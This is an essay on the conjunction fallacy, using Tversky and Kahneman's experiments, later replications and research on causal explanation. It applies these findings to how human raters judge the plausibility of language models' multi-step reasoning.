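# Specific Detail, the Conjunction Fallacy and the Judged Plausibility of Multi-Step Reasoning

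## The conjunction rule and chains of reasoning

The conjunction rule is the law of probability that two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone. "There will be a storm tomorrow and the train will be late" cannot be more likely than "the train will be late", however well the storm would explain the delay. People often break this rule, in ways psychologists can predict. The best-known example is a fictitious woman called Linda, whom most people in the original experiments thought more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The rule also applies to longer chains of claims, such as a forecast, a legal case or a mathematical derivation, where each added step is another thing that could be wrong. Language models now write out such chains before they answer, and people have to judge the reasoning.

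A rater is a person who judges a language model's answers, often to produce data for training or evaluation. Suppose a rater reads a model's twenty-step solution to a physics problem and must decide whether to accept the final answer. Each step looks reasonable, and she has no time to redo the work. The solution is a rationale, which here means any reasoning that a reader sees in support of an answer.

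Rationales come in several forms. A chain of thought is the text a language model produces before its answer, and it is called a reasoning trace when readers see it in full. Many readers never see the full text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace. A model can also write an explanation after it answers, to justify that answer.

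The rater's decision can have effects well beyond the one problem. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same query and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives answers a numerical score, and then train the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), human labellers instead judged the individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems. The training set contained 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or about eleven labelled steps per solution.

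### Why the rule holds

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the paper that made the conjunction fallacy famous, justify the rule by class inclusion. Every situation in which A and B are both true is also a situation in which A is true. The reverse need not hold. So the set of possibilities for "A and B" sits inside the set for A, and a set cannot be more probable than one that contains it:

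P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

This argument holds even if A and B are related, though people sometimes think it requires them to be independent. Suppose a solution's second step is almost certain to be right whenever its first step is. Then "both steps are right" is almost as probable as "the first step is right", but it can't be more probable, because every solution with both steps right also has its first step right. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the rule also holds in several nonstandard theories of probability, so a person can't easily avoid it by claiming to mean something unusual by "probable".

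An attorney who fills in guesses about motive or method may make a case more coherent and so more convincing to a jury, although, as Tversky and Kahneman remark, such additions "can only lower probability". Similarly, when a solution includes more detail than its answer needs, the extra claims may make it read better, but they also give it more ways to be wrong.

### From two claims to twenty steps

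The conjunction rule only puts probabilities in order. To find out how far the probability falls as steps are added, one needs multiplication. For two steps, the probability that both are right equals the probability that the first is right times the probability that the second is right given that the first is. Repeating the move for each further step gives the chain rule:

P(all n steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × P(step n right, given all earlier steps right).

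No factor is larger than 1, so the product stays the same or falls as the solution gets longer. Here, "compounding" means this fall. If every factor is 95%, ten steps are all correct about 60% of the time, and twenty steps about 36%. A rater who wants to be 90% sure that all twenty are correct needs each step to be about 99.5% reliable.

| Chance that each step is right, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
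|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman call the multiplication rule strictly stronger than the conjunction rule. A person can therefore violate the first without violating the second, though the two mistakes are easy to confuse. Suppose the rater thinks each of the twenty steps is 95% likely to be right given the ones before it, and that all twenty together are 80% likely to be right. She has not broken the conjunction rule, because 80% is below 95%, but the correct figure is about 36%, so her estimate is more than forty percentage points too high. An experimenter could detect a violation of the conjunction rule by asking her which of two statements is more probable, but would need her numerical estimates to detect that she had underestimated compounding.

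The figures in the table assume a probability that each step is right given that the earlier ones are right. The chain rule multiplies these probabilities, so the steps need not be independent. But if the rater knows only how often each step is right by itself, say 95% of the time for each of twenty steps, the conjunction rule implies only that the whole solution is right at most 95% of the time. It would be right that often if all the errors fell in the same 5% of solutions, for instance because the model had misread the question and got everything after that wrong.

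The floor comes from a theorem in Ernest Adams's probability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out. A claim's uncertainty is one minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Here the premises are "step 1 is right", "step 2 is right" and so on, and the conclusion is "all the steps are right". With ten steps at 95%, the uncertainties add up to 50%, so the chance that all ten are right is at least 50%. With twenty, they add up to 100% and the theorem guarantees nothing. The chance would in fact be zero if every solution contained exactly one error, equally often at each of the twenty steps. At 99.5% per step, twenty steps have a total uncertainty of 10%, so the rater can be at least 90% confident that all are right, however the errors are related.

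*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) gives some idea of how often real reasoning steps contain errors. It uses human labels for solutions that GPT-4 wrote to 150 competition mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 7.7 steps, and labellers had marked 129 of the 1,152 steps, or 11.2%, as containing errors. If every step carried that risk regardless of the earlier steps, an eight-step solution would be free of error only about 39% of the time. I would not rely on the exact rate, because GPT-4 is an old model and the sample comes from a labelling project that chose many of its solutions for being hard to fault.

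### The answer, the steps and the rationale

When the rater judges how likely the solution is to be good, she could be estimating the probability that the answer is right, that every step is right, or that the answer is right given that the model gave this rationale.

The conjunction rule implies that "the answer is right and so is every step" cannot be more probable than "the answer is right". It can be much less probable, because reasoning that contains a wrong step can still reach the right answer. For example, a student who writes −3 instead of 3 and then squares it still gets the correct result.

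Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. In 130 solutions the answer was right and the reviewers found no error, in 83 the answer was wrong, and in 24 the answer was right despite a false step. The answer was therefore right in 65% of the solutions, but only 55% had both a right answer and no error that the reviewers found. The argument for the answer failed in only two of the 24. In the other 22, the model repaired the error or the error made no difference to what the question asked.

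The size of the gap depends heavily on the task and on what counts as an error. Of the 107 solutions with a false step in the physics set, 22% still ended in the right answer. The corresponding share was 49.5% in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models reason faithfully from a given text. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counts erroneous steps instead of whole solutions, and only 14.4% of those steps carried through to a wrong final answer.

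The rater should therefore read the 36% for her twenty steps as the chance that the whole derivation is sound. The chance that the answer is right is higher, because some flawed solutions still reach it. Suppose half of them do, which is roughly the *GRACE* figure. Then the answer is right in the 36% of cases with no error and in half of the other 64%, for a total of 68%.

A refinement of Adams's logic fits such cases, since a premise that the conclusion does not need should not count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an argument with four premises, p, q, r and s, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The conclusion is "p, and at least one of q and r". Adding all four uncertainties gives an upper limit of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty, which is close to useless. But the conclusion does not depend on s, and leaving it out lowers the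 limit to 5/11. The conclusion also needs only one of q and r, so each counts half, and the limit falls to 3/11. Much the same reasoning applies to a solution that includes an irrelevant remark or reaches an intermediate result by two separate routes. Adding text to a solution never lowers the risk that something in it is false, but it does not always raise the risk that the answer is wrong.

### When a rationale is evidence

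The conjunction rule allows the answer to be more probable *given the rationale* than it was before, because the rationale is new information. The rater might think an answer 70% likely to be right before she reads the rationale and 85% likely afterwards. She might then also think there is a 60% chance that the answer and all the steps are right. She violates the rule only if, on the same information, she rates "right, and by this reasoning" as more probable than "right".

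Whether she *should* move from 70% to 85% depends on how much more often a rationale like this one accompanies right answers than wrong ones. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose that a model produces an equally fluent rationale for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right, and 665 of those come with a fluent rationale. Of the 300 wrong answers, 270 do. The rater is looking at one of these 935 fluent cases, so the chance that its answer is right is

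665 / (665 + 270) ≈ 71%.

Twenty steps of smooth working should have changed her confidence by about one percentage point. If she now feels 90% sure, she is mistakenly treating the rationale as a sign that the answer is right, when it would have looked nearly as good if the answer were wrong. This is neither the conjunction fallacy nor an error about compounding, and she may have judged each step's reliability about right.

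A fluent rationale would be much stronger evidence if fewer wrong answers came with one. If only 30% of them did, her confidence should rise to about 88%. If right and wrong answers had one equally often, it should stay at 70%. In the original example, an answer without a fluent rationale is right only 35 times in 65, or 54%. When nearly every answer has a fluent rationale, having one should barely raise her confidence, but lacking one should lower it considerably.

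The rater seldom knows the 90%, because she sees the rationale the model wrote for this answer but not the one it would have written for a wrong answer. The figure can also depend on how the solutions were chosen. *Let's Verify Step by Step* deliberately showed its labellers the most convincing solutions with wrong answers, on the grounds that feedback on obvious errors is less valuable. In such a pool, how convincing a solution looks is very little guide to whether its answer is right. The problem also arises outside selected pools. Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations as "persuasive but not informative" for the users they tested.

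A rationale deserves more weight when the rater can check it. Wrong answers may come with fluent working nearly as often as right ones, but much less often with working in which a competent reader checking each line finds no mistake. The evidence is then the result of the reader's check, and its strength depends on how many of the false steps she would have caught.

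## Why a fitting detail makes a statement seem more probable

Most people accept the conjunction rule as a general principle but still break it in particular cases. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people can seldom calculate a probability, so they judge how well a statement fits instead. They call this fit representativeness, meaning how well a case or outcome matches one's picture of the person, class or process it comes from. For example, a warm, sunny day is representative of summer.

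Take Linda. The experimenters describe her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. On their account, a reader gets from this to the wrong answer in four steps:

1. The description brings to mind a picture of a politically active woman.
2. The reader compares each statement with the picture. "Linda is a bank teller" matches it badly.
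3. "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" matches it better, because activism is already part of the picture.
4. The reader reports the better match as a higher probability.

Only the fourth step is a mistake. Linda does resemble a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, just as adding eyebrows to a simple drawing of a face makes it look more like another face that has eyebrows. Tversky and Kahneman allow that the fourth step could happen in several ways. Some people may deliberately use resemblance to estimate probability. Others may let it influence their estimate without noticing, or may not realize that the question is about anything other than resemblance.

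### Why the match can improve as the class shrinks

Representativeness is often a sensible guide to probability, because common things tend to be typical. To find cases where the more representative option is less common, Tversky and Kahneman gave the same pairs of options to two groups of students. They asked 105 Stanford undergraduates whether it was more representative of female students there to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds or more than 135 pounds, and 68% chose the narrow range. They asked another 102 students which weight range included more women, and 78% chose over 135 pounds. A weight of 124 or 125 pounds seems typical because it is near the middle of the distribution, but not many women fall within a single pound.

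The second pair was about Hollywood actresses. In the first group, 65% thought it more representative of an actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic. In the other group, 83% thought more actresses voted Democratic than had divorced that often. Repeated divorce is part of the stereotype because people believe it is more common among actresses than among other women, but it can still be rare among actresses.

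Both pairs show why representativeness need not follow the conjunction rule, though neither tests the rule itself, since a woman who weighs 124 pounds is not one of the women over 135. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" can never make the class larger, but it can easily make the description match Linda better, because a fitting feature improves the match however many people it excludes. When the question asked where there were more women, the students also seem to have had little trouble telling "typical" from "common", a distinction most people failed to make with Linda.

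A rater reading a model's physics solution might compare it with their picture of how a competent physicist works. A named theorem or an extra intermediate value could then make the solution fit that picture better, whether or not it made the answer more likely to be correct. This is only an analogy so far, because the experiments described here used short statements about people, patients and games.

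### Linda and Bill

Tversky and Kahneman also invented a man called Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative, compulsive and generally lifeless, and who was strong in mathematics at school. This description is a good fit for an accountant but a poor one for someone who plays jazz for a hobby. They combined the two in the statement "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby".

They first measured the match by itself, asking 88 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to rank eight statements about each character by how much the character resembled a typical member of the class named in each statement. For Linda, 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". For Bill, 87% gave the corresponding order.

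Other participants ranked the same eight statements by probability. Five were fillers, such as "Linda works in a bookstore and takes Yoga classes". Overall, 88% of the rankings put the conjunction above its less fitting part. The average ranks for probability closely matched those for resemblance, with correlations of .96 for Bill and .98 for Linda, where 1 is perfect agreement.

These correlations are good evidence that people were judging resemblance, though the evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the correlations include the filler items and compare averages over many people, which hides individual differences. Some agreement between judged probability and resemblance is also reasonable, since a careful reader would use the description as evidence. Violations of the conjunction rule are harder to defend on those grounds.

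Training in statistics made little difference in this format, although it did help when the experimenters made the overlap between the statements more obvious. The rates of violation were:

| Participants | Bill | Linda |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no background in statistics | 92% | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students with at least one statistics course | 86% | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science with several advanced courses | 83% | 85% |

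Each participant then ranked statements about the other character, but this list had either the conjunction or its separate parts, never both. This let Tversky and Kahneman compare two kinds of violation. They call it a conjunction fallacy when the same person compares "A and B" directly with one of its parts and judges "A and B" more probable. They call it a conjunction error when one group judges "A and B" more probable than a separate group judges the part.

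Tversky and Kahneman had expected direct comparison to help, because they thought even untrained people would notice that the two statements overlapped. It made no consistent difference. Undergraduates gave "feminist bank teller" an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is the most probable, both when the same students ranked the two statements and when separate groups each ranked one of them.

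With eight statements to rank, a person might overlook that one includes another. So Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates Linda's description and just two options, "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". This time 85% chose the conjunction, and the order of the options had no effect.

### Physicians, a tennis champion and a die

Tversky and Kahneman tested experts in their own field by giving 103 practising internists problems about patients. In one problem, a 55-year-old woman has a pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lung) ten days after an operation, and the physician ranks six possible symptoms or pairs of symptoms by probability. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition, and partial paralysis is very atypical.

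Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the pair of symptoms as more probable than the atypical symptom alone, with rates for individual problems ranging from 73% to 100%. A separate group of 32 physicians ranked the symptoms by how representative they were of the patient's condition, and their average ratings correlated above .95 with the average probability ratings in every problem. Expertise may even have given the physicians a clearer picture to match the symptoms against, though the experiment can't show that.

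The next problem was about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title. In October 1980, 93 people imagined that he would reach the 1981 final and ranked four possible outcomes. Of these people, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set". People thought of Borg as extremely strong, and a comeback fits such a player better than a lost set does.

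Both problems still used words for likelihood, which people might understand in different ways. In the die problem, participants placed a bet instead. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and the experimenters would roll it 20 times. Each participant picked one of three sequences and would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls. The sequences were RGRRR, GRGRRR and GRRRRR, where G stands for green and R for red.

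The second sequence is the first with a G in front, so whenever the second turns up, the first does too. The first would win in about one game out of eight, and the second in about one out of twelve. But a third of the letters in the second are Gs, compared with a fifth in the first, so it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce. Of 50 other people who ranked the sequences by how representative they were, 88% ranked the second highest and the third lowest. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the second sequence, as did 62% of those who only imagined the bet.

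### Taking the description away

If people make the error because they match statements to a picture, most of them should stop making it when they have no picture. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by dropping Linda's description and calling her only a "31-year-old woman". Almost everyone then ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as less probable than either of its parts. The error therefore came from the link between the description and the added detail, not from a preference for longer statements or a special appeal in combining "bank teller" with "feminist".

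The added detail must also be compatible with the rest of the statement. Participants thought it probable that Bill was "bored by music", yet they judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either part. Being a feminist clashes only mildly with being a bank teller, and that was not enough to prevent the error. People seem to have judged the statement as a whole. If they had averaged a score for each part, the good fit of "bored by music" should have raised the conjunction above "plays jazz".

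In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) repeated the test without a description in a preregistered study. They asked 130 psychology undergraduates to rate statements about four characters on a scale from 0 to 100, first knowing only the character's name and again after reading a description. They counted an error whenever a student rated the conjunction above at least one of its parts.

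| Character | Errors with the name only | Errors after the description |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | 19% | 45% |
| Bill | 19% | 40% |
| Ollie | 13% | 43% |
| Ashleigh | 21% | 49% |

The description at least doubled the error rate for every character, as representativeness would predict. The rates in the first column are low but not zero. Some of those errors may be noise, since a person who thinks two statements are about equally probable will sometimes give the wrong one a slightly higher number.

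### How common the error is

Even the rates in the second column are only about half those of 1983. Tversky and Kahneman caution that they constructed their problems to elicit the error, so their figures are not an unbiased estimate of how often people make it. The figures don't show that 88% of people will make the error whenever a statement has a fitting detail.

They add that people may overestimate the probability of things that fit considerably more often than they violate the rule. An overestimate breaks the rule only when it is large enough to reverse the order of the two statements, so experimenters who count violations miss the smaller overestimates.

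In Marshall and Meins's first study, with 82 students, the rates were lower still: 37% for Linda, 34% for Bill and 22% for Ollie. The difference from 1983 may be partly due to the format, since these students rated each statement instead of ranking them all. But Marshall and Meins note that Tversky and Koehler found a rate of 70% in 1994 with the same kind of rating. Psychology students may also have learned about Linda in a lecture, but that would not easily explain why Ollie, a character from a 2023 study, had the lowest rate.

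*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* also found significantly lower rates of the error than in 1983 when participants had a mild financial incentive, and rates fell sharply when participants could consult one another. So the error recurs, but how often depends heavily on who the participants are and how the experimenters ask.

The effect also depends on the character described. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered online replication, with 1,032 people, of a 2001 study in which Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, had tested the effect together. Separate groups each estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one label, so a higher average for the combined label would be a conjunction error. The average answer was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for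 "bank tellers and feminists". Adding "feminists" nearly doubled the estimate, which is a substantial effect, especially as the question asked for a count.

The same participants also read about James, a college dropout from a Bohemian family who had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so there was no conjunction error. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the added detail didn't fit James well enough. On average, participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda would be feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James would be artists. "Republican" also seemed less improbable for James than "bank teller" did for Linda, so the added detail had less room to make the description seem more probable. This agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's account, although the comparison covers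 only two characters and the explanation was proposed after the results were known.

The replication also asked about the general population, without giving a description. With Linda's labels, participants showed no conjunction error for American women in general but a small one for Americans in general, with average estimates of 8.6% for bank tellers and 11.0% for people who were both bank tellers and feminists. Chandrashekar and colleagues could not explain the difference.

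### Errors without a stereotype

That small effect suggests that people can break the rule without a stereotype to match. Marshall and Meins found a much larger effect with poker chips. In one round, a single player had to draw a green chip from a bag of 30 green and 90 yellow chips. Her opponents were a team of two, who both had to draw green. One had a bag just like hers, and the other had a bag of 90 green and 30 yellow chips.

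The team can't be more likely to win than she is, because it needs a draw as unlikely as hers and a second draw as well. Her chance of drawing green is 25%, and the chance that both team members do is about 19%. But 60% of the students in the first study, and 55% in the second, thought the team more likely to win. When both team members had bags as unfavourable as hers, the rates fell to 31% and 43%. Adding a likely event made the combination seem more likely, much as adding feminism did for Linda, even though the students had all the numbers. Students who made more errors with the chips also tended to make more with the characters, but the correlations were weak, at .24 and .22.

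In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found similar errors in predictions about moving objects. Participants watched about 0.7 seconds of an animation in which a sphere fell towards a hole in a grassy field while a cannonball flew across the scene. They then estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. At another point in the experiment, they watched the same scene and estimated the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

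The first preregistered experiment had 60 participants and eight such scenes. The average estimate was 37% for the grass alone and 45% for the collision and the grass, and 72% of participants gave the conjunction a higher average estimate. No one mentioned noticing the repeated scenes until the experimenters pointed them out. The same person gave both estimates but never compared them side by side, so these violations fall between a conjunction fallacy and a conjunction error.

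A second experiment with 180 people found almost the same gap and showed that it didn't depend on how the question used "and". A third, with 100 people, used three new kinds of scene. The gap was 10 percentage points for two balls flying towards a bucket, 4 for a ball that might bounce off a backstop into a tube, and 5 for a tower of blocks that might fall.

These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that people predict physical events by running many rough simulations in their heads and counting the outcomes. Any simulation in which the ball hits something and then reaches the grass is also one in which it reaches the grass, so a person who counted correctly would never break the conjunction rule. Representativeness doesn't easily explain the results either, because, as Ludwin-Peery and colleagues point out, a ball in mid-air has no obvious stereotype to match. In follow-up work,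 people who made large errors about Linda also tended to make large errors about dice, but neither kind of error correlated with errors about physics, which suggests a separate mechanism. Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026), in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, still describe the cognitive roots of the fallacy as unclear.

One possibility is that the added event helped people see how the outcome could come about by supplying a cause. A collision would knock the sphere away from the hole, a backstop would send the ball into the tube, and a heavy block in the right place would keep the tower standing.

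## How added causes and intermediate steps change belief in an outcome

Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" made the statement about Linda seem more probable because feminism fitted her description. Adding a cause can also make a statement seem more probable because the cause explains the outcome, even if it doesn't fit the person or situation especially well. Tversky and Kahneman treat this as a second way people come to break the conjunction rule.

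Two of their crime problems show the difference. In one, participants thought it more likely that a violent policeman was in the heroin trade and had recently assaulted a suspect than that he was in the heroin trade. The assault fits a violent man but doesn't explain the drug dealing. In the other, participants judged how likely a police investigation of a mild-mannered importer was to conclude that he had killed an employee, and the added claim was a reason for the killing.

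### A heart attack, a runner and a motive

The simplest causal problem concerns Mr. F., who was included by chance in a health survey of adult men in British Columbia. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second, although the problem gave no description of Mr. F. that either statement could match.

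They then gave another 90 people a version that broke the link between age and illness. These people chose between "Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks" and that claim plus "Mr. G. is over 55 years old", where Mr. G. was an unrelated man from the survey. Errors fell to 29%. Each separate claim was as probable as before, so about half of the original error seems to have come from the connection between the claims. That connection may not have to be causal. Age is more a risk factor for heart attacks than a cause in the ordinary sense, and Tversky and Kahneman call the link "causal (or correlational)".

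Another problem was about Peter, a college runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4:06. The researchers asked 96 Stanford undergraduates to rank several outcomes of his next race, including running the second half-mile in under 1:55, running the mile in under 4 minutes, and doing both. Of the students, 76% ranked the combination above at least one of its parts, and 48% ranked it above both. Peter would break four minutes by running a fast second half, so each part makes the other easier to believe. The students who ranked the combination above both parts can't have been averaging the two, because an average would fall between them.

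None of the 96 participants ranked a mile under 4 minutes as more likely than a mile under 4:06. They evidently understood that one outcome can include another, at least when comparing times for the same distance.

Mr. P., an importer, is described as a meek, rather secretive man with an earlier conviction for smuggling, and the police are investigating him. One group of students ranked four possible conclusions of the investigation by probability, including "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". For a second group, this statement continued "to prevent him from talking to the police". The longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one, because he could have killed the employee for other reasons. But 50% of the second group ranked the longer statement above "Mr. P. is a drug addict", while 23% of the first group ranked the shorter one above it.

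The killing's average rank improved from 3.17 to 2.90, where 1 is the most probable. A statement's rank is one plus the number of statements above it, so overtaking drug addiction accounts for the whole improvement. On balance, the motive didn't move the killing past either of the other two conclusions, espionage and child molestation, and murder still didn't look like the obvious result of the investigation.

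From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act under three conditions:

1. The motive is a reasonable explanation of the act.
2. It seems fairly likely by itself.
3. It isn't obvious, meaning that people don't think of it as soon as they hear about the act.

The third condition makes sense if people judge how likely an act is partly by how easily they can explain it. Reading a motive they had already thought of would then make the act only slightly easier to explain.

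### Forecasts with a story attached

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates about events that might happen in 1983. Half estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The second event is one way for the first to happen, but students gave it an average probability of 3.1%, compared with 2.2% for the first.

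That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The estimates were again higher when the question supplied a cause:

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The USA and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

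These averages are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate for the diplomatic break. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that oil prices had a smaller effect because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already thinks of prices, which would fit their third condition. But the students' estimate for the flood rose by a still smaller proportion, even though a Californian earthquake is not an obvious cause of a flood.

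An added cause may make an outcome seem more likely partly by reminding people of a way it could happen. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In the same paper, one group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and another group estimated how many seven-letter words they would find with "n" in sixth place. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place, but the "ing" ending makes words much easier to recall. Likewise, "earthquake in California" helps people imagine a catastrophic flood.

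The forecasters have a possible defence. Separate groups gave the two estimates, so although the results are conjunction errors, no forecaster contradicted themselves. Someone who hadn't considered an invasion of Poland might reasonably think a diplomatic break more likely after reading about the invasion, and might then also give a higher estimate for the break alone. The mistake would lie mostly in the low estimate from the group asked only about the break, who would have failed to imagine what could cause it. The defence is much weaker for Mr. F. and the runner, where the same people saw both statements at once.

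Tversky and Kahneman offer a different explanation. They think people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause happened than how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 2% chance, and thinks an invasion would have a 20% chance of leading to a diplomatic break. The chance of both is 2% of 20%, or 0.4%. But the 20% comes to mind first and raises her estimate, even though she is trying to judge the chance of both.

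Tversky and Kahneman accept that forecasters can use scenarios to stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds on its probability. They object to using a scenario as the main way of estimating a probability. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a good story, but the same plan could fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

### When two causes make one story

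An added cause sometimes strengthens belief in an outcome. *Causal Attribution As Mechanism-Based Story Construction* (Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon, 1994) argues that it does so when people can combine it with the other causes in a single mechanism (the process by which a cause produces its effect).

Their example is a woman called Kim, who had a traffic accident last night. On their account, a person who reads the explanation that Kim is near-sighted imagines her driving without seeing well. The person has read nothing about the road, so they assume it was normal. They then imagine what happens next and judge how likely an accident is. If they also read that the road was very slick, an accident seems more likely in the imagined scene, and they report that the longer explanation is more probable.

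The same thing shouldn't happen with explanations that give only statistical associations, which Ahn and colleagues call covariation. For instance, "Kim is much more likely to have traffic accidents than other people are" gives no reason for her accidents. Neither does adding that accidents were also much more likely last night, so the reader still has no scene to imagine.

To test this, 31 Michigan undergraduates rated, from 1 to 7, how probable it was that a given explanation for an event was at least part of the true one. Each student saw mechanisms for three of the six events and covariation for the other three. For each event, they rated the two causes separately and together.

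| Type of explanation | One cause | Both causes |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 4.80 | 5.22 |
| Covariation | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Explanations with two mechanisms scored 0.42 points higher than those with one, while adding a second covariation did not raise the score. The gain is modest and comes from a small group of students. The two kinds of explanation also differ in more than mechanism, since "near-sighted and not wearing her glasses" is more vivid than a comparison of accident rates. It scored higher even as a single cause.

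In a second task, other students judged one cause after learning that the other was true. This knowledge lowered their average rating for a mechanism from 4.25 to 3.73 but hardly changed it for covariation (4.08 to 4.17). Ahn and colleagues explain the fall by the same process. A person who knows that the road was slick has already built a story that accounts for the accident without Kim's eyesight. People therefore rated poor eyesight as a better explanation when they considered it together with slick roads, but as a worse one when they had already explained the accident by the roads.

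*Causal Attribution as a Search for Underlying Mechanisms* (Ahn and Bailenson, 1996) developed the account further. According to *Heuristics Used in Reasoning with Multiple Causes and Effects* (Ahn and Nosek, 1998), that work found that adding a second cause raised people's ratings more when the two causes made a more coherent story. When the causes didn't fit together, people did not necessarily rate two causes above one, and sometimes rated them lower. These results count against the idea that people simply prefer longer explanations.

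Crisp-Bright and Feeney (2009), in *Causal conjunction fallacies*, found that the fallacy was most common when the parts of a conjunction had a strong causal link, less common when the link was weak and least common when there was none. In a second experiment, having to hold other material in memory made the fallacy more common for strong links but not for weak ones. They think a strong link makes the wrong answer so tempting that people need some mental effort to resist it.

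### Answering the question in the wrong direction

In Ahn and colleagues' first task, students had to reason back from the accident to its causes. Ahn and Nosek suspect that people find this awkward and reason forwards instead. If C1 and C2 are the causes and E is the effect, students were asked for P(C1 and C2, given E), which can never be larger than P(C1, given E). But people may answer with P(E, given C1 and C2), the probability that the two causes would produce the effect. This can be larger than P(E, given C1), since a near-sighted driver is more likely to crash on a slick road.

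People do confuse the two directions of a conditional probability in other settings. Ahn and Nosek cite a study by Eddy, who told physicians that a mammogram is positive for 79.2% of patients who have breast cancer. Only 1% of patients had cancer, and the correct probability of cancer after a positive result was 7.7%, but 95 out of 100 physicians estimated it at about 75%.

To test their idea, Ahn and Nosek used the same events as causes in one story and as effects in another. In the first story, cold parents and poor health can each make a baby cry more than average. In the second, constant crying makes parents colder and damages the baby's health. With both stories, participants were told that a baby called Amy cries a lot. For the first story, they judged how likely it was that she cried because her parents were cold and she was ill. For the second, they judged how likely it was that her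 crying would make her parents cold and make her ill. The second question already runs from cause to effect, so participants don't have to reverse it. As Ahn and Nosek expected, the fallacy was much less common with questions of that kind.

This fits well with Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of the forecasts. In both cases, people seem to judge how well the cause would produce the effect and give too little weight to whether the cause is present.

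### The same data with a different explanation

If people rely on a causal story when they judge probability, changing the story should change their judgement even when the data stay the same. Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian Inference*, tested this with students at the University of Toulouse.

In one scenario, the students read that muscle tone, magnesium level and quality of sleep were all high in 40% of people, all low in another 40%, and mixed in the remaining 20%. They also read a supposed scientific explanation of the pattern. In some explanations, the three factors formed a causal chain. In another, magnesium improved both sleep and muscle tone, but neither of those affected the other. The students then judged how likely it was that Mary, who sleeps well, also has good muscle tone.

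The story affected the students' answers in all three experiments. Judgements were higher on average when a causal chain connected the two factors than when they shared a common cause. They were also higher when students reasoned from cause to effect than from effect to cause. Bes and colleagues think a chain is easier to turn into an explanation because a common cause needs two separate mechanisms.

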